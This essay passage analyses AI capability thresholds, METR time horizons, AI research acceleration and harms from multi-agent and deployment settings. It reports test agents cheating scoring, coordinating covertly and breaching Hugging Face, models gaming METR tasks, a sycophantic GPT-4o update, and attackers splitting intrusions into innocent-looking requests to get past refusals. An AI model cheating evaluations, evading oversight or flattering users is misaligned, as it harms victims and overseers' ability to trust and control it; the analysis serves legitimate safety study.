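METR's time horizon replaces the pass mark with a continuous scale. METR gives a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people took to do each. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

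chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

This curve also gives a rough idea of how early Anthropic's 2023 alarm would have tripped. If *b* is 1, for illustration, a model with a 20-minute horizon would succeed on a four-hour task about 8% of the time. With ten tries, it would pass such a task a little more than half the time, which is enough to reach the alarm's pass mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that horizons doubled about every four months in METR's original data. At that pace, a model would need about 14 months to go from a 20-minute horizon to a four-hour one, so the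 alarm could have come more than a year before models could reliably do the tasks in the test.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So thresholds set at equal multiples of task length may take different amounts of progress to reach.

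The human times are uncertain too. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but individual horizons were much less stable. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of four hours could then be anything from under two hours to over nine, which covers Anthropic's entire two-to-eight-hour range. With horizons doubling every four months, the same error would shift the date at which a model crossed a threshold by nearly five months either way. The trend is therefore useful for planning, but a single measurement is a poor basis for deciding that a model has crossed a threshold.

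### Why the measure reached its ceiling

METR can only estimate a model's time horizon using tasks that the model sometimes fails. By spring 2026 the best models were completing most of its longest tasks, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Long tasks are expensive to build because each one takes skilled people days of paid work. With only a few tasks at the top of the range, one more success or failure can change the estimate a lot.

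In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Cheating here means obtaining the score without doing the task as intended. Neither way of counting is obviously right, because a model that finds a flaw in the scoring has not shown that it can do the work, but it has shown considerable skill of a kind that matters for safety. If time horizons double every four months, the gap between the two estimates amounts to about a year and a half of progress. A developer with a threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, could not have said whether the model had passed it.

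METR published a new version of its tests on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, so it isn't surprising that models do worse on tasks that call for judgement.

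Naam makes a stronger complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark the results, and that data on how OpenAI and Google staff actually use AI show much shorter horizons. He says the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time in real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. If he is right, a threshold based on benchmark horizons is cautious, because models cross it before they can do the equivalent work in practice. But he used little or no data from Anthropic, where outside investigators found the clearest acceleration. He says Anthropic had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

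### Passing the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

The checkpoint that replaced the 2023 alarm was also a way to rule out the AI research threshold. If a model could not do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour tasks on its own, Anthropic (2024) would conclude that it was below that threshold. The company promised that once a model could do them, it would specify the required safeguards in more detail, test directly for the threshold, and review its list of hazards. It also aimed to have stronger security ready, or nearly ready, by then.

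Anthropic's policy changelog has no date for reaching the checkpoint, but METR's measurements allow an outside estimate. Its January 2026 table lists a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent figures by up to 20%, but that still leaves Opus 4.5 above four hours. An Anthropic model therefore probably reached the checkpoint during 2025. A much more exact estimate isn't possible because Anthropic did not say how often a model had to succeed or what counted as a "wide range".

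The list of thresholds did change around that time. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes and described the safeguards for AI research more fully. Its rewritten policy of February 2026 included a threshold for sabotage. These changes resemble the promised review, but Anthropic did not link either update to the checkpoint in the changelog.

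The changes also stayed close to dangers Anthropic already knew about. Adding state weapons programmes extended an existing category, and the company had discussed misaligned models since 2023. In 2024 Anthropic put cyberattack on a watch list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards at a level it could not yet specify, but none of the four thresholds in its July 2026 policy is for cyberattack. A review prompted by autonomy would have had good reason to consider it, since the skills AI agents use for long software tasks also help them hack.

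The checkpoint had let Anthropic rule out the AI research threshold with a comparatively simple test. Once models could pass that test, the company had to assess the threshold itself. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* lists the kinds of evidence it used: hard programming problems, optimising small pieces of code, training a language model, writing a compiler and a survey of its own staff. A model can do well on all the technical tasks and still be unable to replace a junior researcher, who also has to choose what to work on and notice when a result is wrong.

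In 2024 Anthropic committed to treating a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. This put the company in a difficult position in February 2026, when it had doubts about ruling out the AI research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6.

### A threshold that kept changing

Anthropic's rewritten policy shifted the focus from what one model could do to how fast AI as a whole was improving. The main test is whether the rate of progress has doubled and automated research plausibly helped cause the doubling. The threshold can also be met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

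If computation and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, that year's gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

In the April edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic compared the current rate of progress with the rate it would expect without much help from AI. In July it added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much. If progress without AI would have slowed to half its old pace, and AI help brought it back to the old pace, the rate has doubled under the April wording but not under the July wording, since progress is no faster than before.

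Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that steady progress might continue. This seems a fair choice for unlisted hazards, since the total pace of progress determines how quickly people have to deal with new abilities. But in the example, AI would be responsible for half of all progress without crossing the July threshold, even though that would be a large change in who was doing the research. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggested that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. Its checkpoint of two to eight hours had been both earlier and easier to measure.

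### What the figures showed in 2026

By autumn 2026 several measures of AI research automation were available, and they differed widely:

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research at Anthropic that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Growth in benchmark scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8 | METR, using Anthropic's index |
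| Staff estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times their output without AI | Anthropic's employees |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Well-defined research tasks of a few days, under human direction | OpenAI |

The first measure rose quickly. It has some of the qualities of a good warning, because it gives a graded figure long before full automation and shows a clear trend. Its weakness is that Claude models rated how much of the work Claude led. If they overrated Claude's contribution, the warning would come too early, and if they underrated it, the measure would hide the change.

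In September Anthropic reported that it had not found a sustained doubling in the rate of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's findings, reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR had meanwhile spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, with access to staff and to scores for unreleased models. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. It would not have been surprised if the true pace were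 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

A threshold set at exactly double falls in the middle of that range, so the measurements could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it, and the question became a matter of judgment. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, read METR's public findings as showing that it had. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also noted that Anthropic had told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met four days later, on 10 November.

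In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had crossed the line that Anthropic declared crossed in November, that warning came almost four months late. At twice the historical pace, those four months would have produced about eight months of ordinary progress.

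People outside the company had even less to go on. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump, and that the unreleased models make the acceleration visible. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have given others a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right, but outsiders cannot check the decision to redact.

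AI can raise personal productivity far more than it speeds up progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, a figure METR drew from informal polls and interviews. Model capabilities improved only about twice as fast. Some of the gap is probably exaggeration, and some arises because researchers still have to wait for experiments. A threshold based on staff productivity would have been crossed much sooner than the one Anthropic chose.

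METR also learned that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting researchers who were still in charge of the work. Autonomy tests measure what a model can do alone, so they do not directly measure this kind of acceleration. A company could double its pace with models that still needed regular supervision.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It described a system that does research tasks a skilled person would need a few days to finish, while people set the priorities. Someone still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

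It is unclear whether this puts OpenAI at its own High level for self-improvement, because that level depends on how much a model helps the whole research staff, while OpenAI defines the intern by the tasks it can do. A system that takes on multi-day tasks could meet the High standard if every researcher used it well, or fall short if supervising and correcting it took up much of the time saved. OpenAI would have to compare its researchers' present output with a 2024 baseline, which would take judgement, much as it did at Anthropic.

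The two companies' upper thresholds are also far apart. OpenAI's backstop definition of Critical is roughly five times the 2024 pace of progress, while Anthropic's threshold is twice the earlier pace. A company progressing steadily at three times the old rate would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's backstop. OpenAI's other definition, a superhuman research scientist, might be met sooner, but someone would also have to decide when a model had become superhuman at research.

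### What a loose alarm is worth

Anthropic's fixed test of 2023 could have met the timing condition for coverage with more than a year to spare, but the company decided that the level tested did not justify the safeguards attached to it. The threshold it adopted later is closer to the real danger, and by the time anyone could agree that the pace of AI progress had doubled, the faster progress had been under way for months. Developers can make this worse by revising a threshold just as their models approach it. They need not be acting in bad faith, since people usually notice a definition's flaws only when they have to apply it.

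Specialists also underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If specialists can be that far off about a trend they study, a threshold that depends on their judgement will often be triggered late.

A supporter can reply that even a vague warning makes people examine models more closely. Anthropic's sabotage reports are the best evidence for this. The company wrote one for Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. McCandlish likewise says that Anthropic began the work with METR because it expected progress to keep accelerating. In both cases the scrutiny came before any declaration that a model had crossed the threshold.

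This is a good argument for having the threshold, though it depends on how a company responds to doubt. Anthropic treated an unclear threshold as a reason to investigate. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, however, OpenAI used an unclear threshold to argue that safeguards against misalignment did not apply. A developer could limit this discretion by keeping its 2024 rule that a threshold counts as crossed unless the company can show otherwise, and by reporting each new model against both the old and current definitions.

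## Harms assembled from many modest capabilities or many agents

Most thresholds in safety frameworks apply to one model and one ability at a time. But severe harm can result from combining several modest abilities, from people running one model thousands of times, or from many copies of a model working together. In each case, the danger can grow while every test result stays below its threshold.

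### Small gains over many steps

Suppose a harmful project has ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. If a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing the project is

0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

If a newer model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, the chance is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%.

The chance of completing the project would have risen more than fivefold, but a developer that tested the ten skills separately would see each score rise by 15 percentage points and might reasonably call that steady progress. The table also includes an intermediate model.

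| Success at each step | Chance of completing ten steps | Chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts | Longest project completed at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 68% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 35% | 99% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 60% | Over 99.9% | 13 steps |

The figures for ten attempts assume that a failed attempt has no consequences. That is roughly true for someone trying to break into many computer systems, but false for someone who has to buy laboratory equipment without attracting police attention. Where this assumption holds, the 80% model with ten tries is more likely to succeed than the 95% model with one.

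Independence is also a simplification, because a model that notices a failed step can try it again. One retry at each step would raise the 80% model's success per step to 96%, and its chance of completing the project from 11% to 66%. A user can add retries by changing the software around the model, so the model can become much more dangerous after its developer has tested it.

Small gains multiply like this only if the model improves at every step. If it went from 80% to 95% on one step and stayed the same on the other nine, its chance of completing the project would rise from 11% to 13%. The need for improvement at every step is a good argument for generic categories. Correlations between benchmarks suggest that models tend to improve at many things together, and a general score or a time horizon would register a gain spread over ten skills better than ten separate thresholds would. For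 a listed hazard, a developer could get similar information by testing a whole project from start to finish, but it can't do that for a hazard nobody has named.

The argument is weaker when a model is very bad at one step. A model that does each of nine steps correctly 95% of the time but always fails the tenth will never complete the project alone, so a test of the model alone would find no danger. If a person can reliably do the tenth step, the person and model together will succeed about 63% of the time.

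### Rare events over many runs

Scale can make a harm likely even if the model never improves. Suppose a model does something harmful in one run out of every 1,000. The chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 runs is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If a model fails once in every 1,000 runs on average, a developer that tests it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The developer would need about 3,000 test runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A company that ran the model a million times a day could expect about 1,000 failures a day.

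The same arithmetic applies whether the model is succeeding at a difficult task or misbehaving on an easy one. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time looks incapable in a test of ability. Anthropic's 2023 alarm, which counted one success in ten tries as a pass, would almost always have missed that ability.

The calculation counts events without measuring the damage they do, and most rare misbehaviour is harmless. It also treats runs as independent, but the same faulty instruction or broken tool can affect thousands of runs at once, so a company might see no failures for months and then many on the same day. Runs can also affect one another, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

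### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its models in mid-September 2025 and announced two months later that it had disrupted an espionage campaign. According to SecureWorld's *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate 80–90% of the intrusion work. They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

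The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* recounts the scepticism it met. It is hard to say what doing 85% of an intrusion means, because the remaining 15% may include the most important decisions. But even a roughly correct figure would be important, because if the attackers were limited by their own time and AI took over 80–90% of it, the same team could handle five to ten times as many targets.

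Anthropic reported that the attackers gave Claude small tasks that looked innocent without the rest of the plan. Security staff do tasks like these, such as surveying a network and looking for its weaknesses, every day with their employer's permission. A test of whether a model refuses requests for an attack would not have caught this, since each request could have come from a legitimate customer.

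The harm was a cyberattack, a familiar hazard category for which OpenAI had a threshold and Anthropic had only its watch list. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. A model that does most of an intrusion while people direct the rest has removed a bottleneck but has not automated the whole operation, so testers could have argued for or against a High rating.

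Tests of single models revealed part of the risk. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company's evaluations had shown cyber abilities doubling in six months, and that it had recently argued that AI had become useful to attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic was still surprised by how quickly attackers used those abilities at scale. Its tests could not show how much a skilled team would add to the model, or that such a team would choose Claude. Anthropic learned of the campaign by monitoring how customers used its product.

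### The breach of Hugging Face

Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, which arose from a test OpenAI was running in July 2026 to measure its models' hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, and intended to keep them apart.

About 1,200 of these agents found a way to leave messages for one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could cheat it. OpenAI describes the goal slightly differently, as finding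 solutions to the test.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the agents got onto the internet and then into Hugging Face's systems. Less than 13 hours after first getting into those systems, they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

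The applicable category was again cyberattack. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, High, not Critical. Most of the activity came from the other, a research model of similar scale that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents, so some of the behaviour that surprised the company came from abilities it had chosen to develop.

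Tests of single agents could have revealed some of this. The test measured hacking skill, and individual agents made several of the important discoveries, which others then copied. OpenAI also reviewed the research model's training records and found that cheating had increased as training went on. The rate of unauthorised messages had stayed roughly constant, but the messages had become more serious.

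There had also been direct warnings. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another in May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to a run of the same hacking test and found agents exchanging messages through a shared service, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. For this part of the risk, a rule about what staff had to do with test results would have helped more than better tests.

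Testing a lone agent could not have shown how a group would behave. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments and shared the results with the others.

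METR qualifies this finding because it did not run experiments to measure how hard those milestones were, and because the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring system, so part of their cooperation may have been wasted effort. Three investigators spent six days on a very large number of records and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls often unreliable. They could not run the main model themselves. The comparison between the group and a lone agent is therefore an informed judgement, not the result of a controlled experiment.

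The breach also shows how a rare action by one agent can matter when agents are connected. A single agent started the main message board. Nobody knows how likely any one agent was to do that, but if the chance was 0.1%, a board would appear in about one in ten trials of 100 agents. Among 10,000 agents, a board would almost certainly appear, and other agents would then find it and join in. A small trial would probably have missed both the first message and what followed.

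### Testing groups of agents

Anthropic foresaw this difficulty almost three years earlier. In its first policy, it sketched what testing might look like for a future model at its level 4, and warned that measuring such a model's true abilities could be extremely hard because nobody could easily predict what many cooperating AIs with significant resources would achieve. But it did not propose a test for groups of AIs, and the tasks it specified, for level 3, each used a single model.

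OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves more room for testing groups of agents. It calls for evaluating a model with the best available software around it, and it covers agents that only OpenAI's staff use if those agents substantially advance the state of the art. A tester could read these provisions as covering a team of agents. But the thresholds describe what "the model" can do, without specifying whether that means one copy or several hundred.

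Whether a test evaluates one agent or a group matters for the Critical level of cyber ability. A model can reach this level by devising new attack strategies and carrying them out from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a general goal. After the breach, OpenAI wrote that autonomous agents can work together and "successfully attack hardened production environments". That looks close to Critical if the test evaluates a group of 700 agents, but a High rating is easier to defend if it evaluates one. A model's rating could therefore depend on how many copies a tester runs.

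Defenders face the same problem. OpenAI warned that agents can combine weaknesses into attack routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". A security team that rates flaws one by one may find each minor, just as a developer that tests skills one by one may find each modest.

OpenAI has since changed its practice. According to its account of managing risk, by November 2026 it had teams of its strongest models continually trying to break out of its test systems, including by contacting agents they should have no way to reach. These tests show whether the barriers hold, but they provide less evidence about what a group of models could do once outside. To study that, a developer would need a closed environment large enough to resemble the real world.

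Group tests are also expensive, and the right size is hard to choose. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI to investigate one incident. A test with 50 agents might not predict what 700 would do, especially if the larger group divides its work in ways the smaller one doesn't. A developer could run the same task with groups of several sizes. If each doubling changes the results only a little, the developer can estimate the results for larger groups with some confidence. If the results jump suddenly, the developer would have to test at the size it plans to use.

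### Harms that build up across a society

The breach of Hugging Face fell far below OpenAI's severity threshold. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A framework that applies a catastrophe threshold to each event separately could exclude all 80, even if together they showed that something was going badly wrong.

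*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, applies this concern to whole societies. It argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any sudden takeover by AI. Companies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of that work, institutions will depend less on people, and votes and consumer choices will carry less weight. The effects could reinforce one another, since economic power influences politics and politics sets the rules of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could become effectively irreversible.

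The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, such as security weaknesses and the erosion of economic and political institutions, gradually make society less resilient, until a shock it could otherwise have survived causes a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument, but the loss of human influence they describe could happen even if everything seemed to be working.

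OpenAI's requirement that a tracked harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" tends to exclude both. A slow loss of influence is not instantaneous. It could count as irremediable, since both papers describe an end state that people could not undo, but someone would have to show this before the end state arrived. Until then, a government or company could almost always still do something, so the harm looks remediable at each review.

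Suppose some measure of people's influence over important decisions falls by 7% a year. A reviewer who compares each year with the last sees a small decline that better policy could reverse, but after ten years the measure has fallen by more than half (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). Comparing each year with a fixed starting point would make the trend clear, but there is no agreed way to measure influence. OpenAI also requires a capability test that closely tracks the harm, and its severity bar, set in deaths and dollars, leaves no obvious place for a loss of political power.

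The criterion has a reasonable defence. A company that tests models before release is badly placed to manage a change that takes decades and depends on what thousands of other organisations do. OpenAI made a similar point when it dropped persuasion from its tracked categories, saying that many of the problems with persuasion need systemic or societal solutions. Anthropic's first policy likewise covered only direct damage. Slow harms also leave more time for laws and institutions to respond, whereas a sudden attack might leave none. The criterion is a sensible way to divide the work if somebody else is handling the slow harms.

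One objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that AI systems that reliably did what people asked would also protect their interests. People could use them to understand policy, organise and bargain, and shareholders could still profit from them. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that a firm or state that kept people in charge even when that was less efficient would lose ground to competitors that did not. This competitive pressure probably varies a great deal between a software company and a court, and its strength is an empirical question.

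Another objection concerns the idea that governments serve people because they need them. Countries that live largely on oil revenue, where rulers depend less on taxpayers, offer an imperfect test. Many of their governments answer poorly to citizens, which fits the argument. But Norway, which has earned enormous sums from oil, remains a healthy democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Dependence on citizens seems to matter, but other things also keep governments accountable.

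A different problem for Kasirzadeh's account is that small harms do not always add up. Some offset one another, and societies often recover between shocks. It may be impossible to tell accumulating damage from unrelated misfortunes until the collapse comes. A sceptic could also say that the final shock causes most of the harm. If an engineered pandemic brought down a weakened society, the existing category for biological weapons would cover the cause. Kasirzadeh would presumably answer, correctly, that the same pandemic would do far less damage to a resilient society. But that is mainly a reason to strengthen hospitals and governments, and it doesn't give developers a threshold to set for a model.

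### Whether autonomy or general ability is always involved

Supporters of generic categories can reply that all these harms still need autonomy or general ability somewhere, so a developer that tracks those abilities will get a warning even if no specific category provides one. This reply works better for some of the cases than for others.

Autonomy works best as a stand-in for the hazard in the ten-step project, which becomes dangerous when a model improves across many skills at once. It also works reasonably well for the Hugging Face case, where the agents pursued their goals for days without human direction. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had longer to reason, which suggests that the capacity for sustained work mattered. But OpenAI had no threshold for long-range autonomy, and a test of one agent's autonomy would not have measured the number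 of agents or the connection between them.

The reply also holds surprisingly well for gradual disempowerment, at least in its extreme form. People would lose most of their economic importance only if AI could do nearly all valuable work, which would take great general ability and considerable autonomy. If Karnofsky is right that AI becomes skilled at AI research before most other research, it would probably cross a research automation threshold well before it had replaced most workers. The coverage claim could therefore hold on dependence and timing, but it would still fail on response, because protecting a model's weights from theft does not stop many companies from replacing their staff with the model.

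Milder forms of accumulation are harder for supporters of these stand-ins to explain. A model doesn't need to plan for days to flood a public consultation with plausible letters or to wear down people's trust in what they read. Models from several years ago could write such text, and the harm grows as more people use them. When the harm comes from a rare event across many runs, the model's ability may not change at all as the number of runs grows.

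Even these harms require some general ability, since a model that could not write could cause none of them, but this does not help a developer choose a threshold. A capability threshold is useful only if it separates models that could contribute to a harm from models that could not, and for these harms that line depends on how many people or agents use the model. If one company ran ten isolated agents and another used an identical model to run ten thousand agents that could communicate with one another, both models would get the same score on a test of a single agent.

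## Harms that come from how and where a system is deployed

A company can run more copies of a model, give it new tools, open it to a different group of users or stop checking its work, all without changing the model. Any of these changes in deployment can make harm more likely while the model's score on a capability test stays the same.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took this idea further in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in Normal Tech in March 2024. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying who will use it and in what setting. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open a link might use the same words as a genuine email from a manager. The danger is in the linked page, which the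 model has no access to, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

The same problem arises whenever the person making the request controls what the model knows. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading framing afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. Even a model that refused perfectly would still be useful to such a person, while an overcautious one would turn away honest users.

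They would therefore put most defences, such as email scanners, where attackers use a model's output. They also favour monitoring customer accounts, because an analyst can review hundreds of queries together, along with what happened afterwards, whereas a model has to judge each request as it arrives. Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim to misuse and admit exceptions. They think it is important to train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, because such images are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also accept that studying the model makes sense when the problem is bad legal or medical advice. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

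The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that testing or training models for safety is useless. The sides mainly differ over how often a harmful request looks different from a legitimate one. Phishing requests almost never do, but requests about biological weapons sometimes do, because few people need step-by-step help with a dangerous pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a developer would have to make a model refuse all questions about bioengineering to be sure it could not assist a bioterrorist. But blocking only the most suspicious requests still reduces the risk, because it slows an attacker's project even if the model answers general questions.

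Their argument also dates from a time when most people used AI by typing requests into a chatbot. An AI agent that works for hours inside a computer network can gather far more evidence about its situation than a chatbot can, but Anthropic's tests in 2026 gave reason to worry that it may misinterpret that evidence.

Capability tests leave out context so that models can be compared fairly. A tester gives each model the same tasks, tools and number of attempts, and supervises them all in the same way. These are the conditions that vary most after release. A tester can simulate some of them, for instance by connecting a model to a web browser, but cannot easily simulate hundreds of millions of people using it for months.

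### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later, on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, all with the same default personality.

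The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that it felt slightly off, but the company decided to release it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company had no release test for sycophancy, even though its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

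OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. People tend to rate agreement highly, so the user trial had the same bias as the new reward. A larger trial would not have removed that bias and would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

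The update required no new ability, since models had been able to flatter people for years, and tests of autonomy or AI research do not measure flattery. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked categories ten days earlier, but keeping it would probably not have helped. Persuasion tests measure how far a model moves someone towards a chosen opinion, while a sycophantic model reinforces the opinion the person already has. The update was also well below OpenAI's severity threshold, since the company did not link any death or serious injury to it.

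This case only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because sycophancy is a property of a model, and a developer can test for it before release without knowing anything about individual users. OpenAI has since added such tests to its process. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5, the more capable model that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. A threshold on general ability would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 as the riskier of the two for this harm.

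Testing a model alone is less useful for learning how months of conversation affect people. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study can't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. But if heavy use is part of the cause, the harm depends on how long a person talks to the model as well as on what the model says.

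OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts weekly users at over 800 million, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that its estimate may change materially. Clinicians who judged the model's replies in such conversations agreed only 71–77% of the time.

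Rare conditions are also hard to detect accurately. Suppose a detector finds 80% of heavily attached users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, 15 would be heavily attached, and the detector would find 12 of them. It would also flag about 10 others, so nearly half its alerts would be false.

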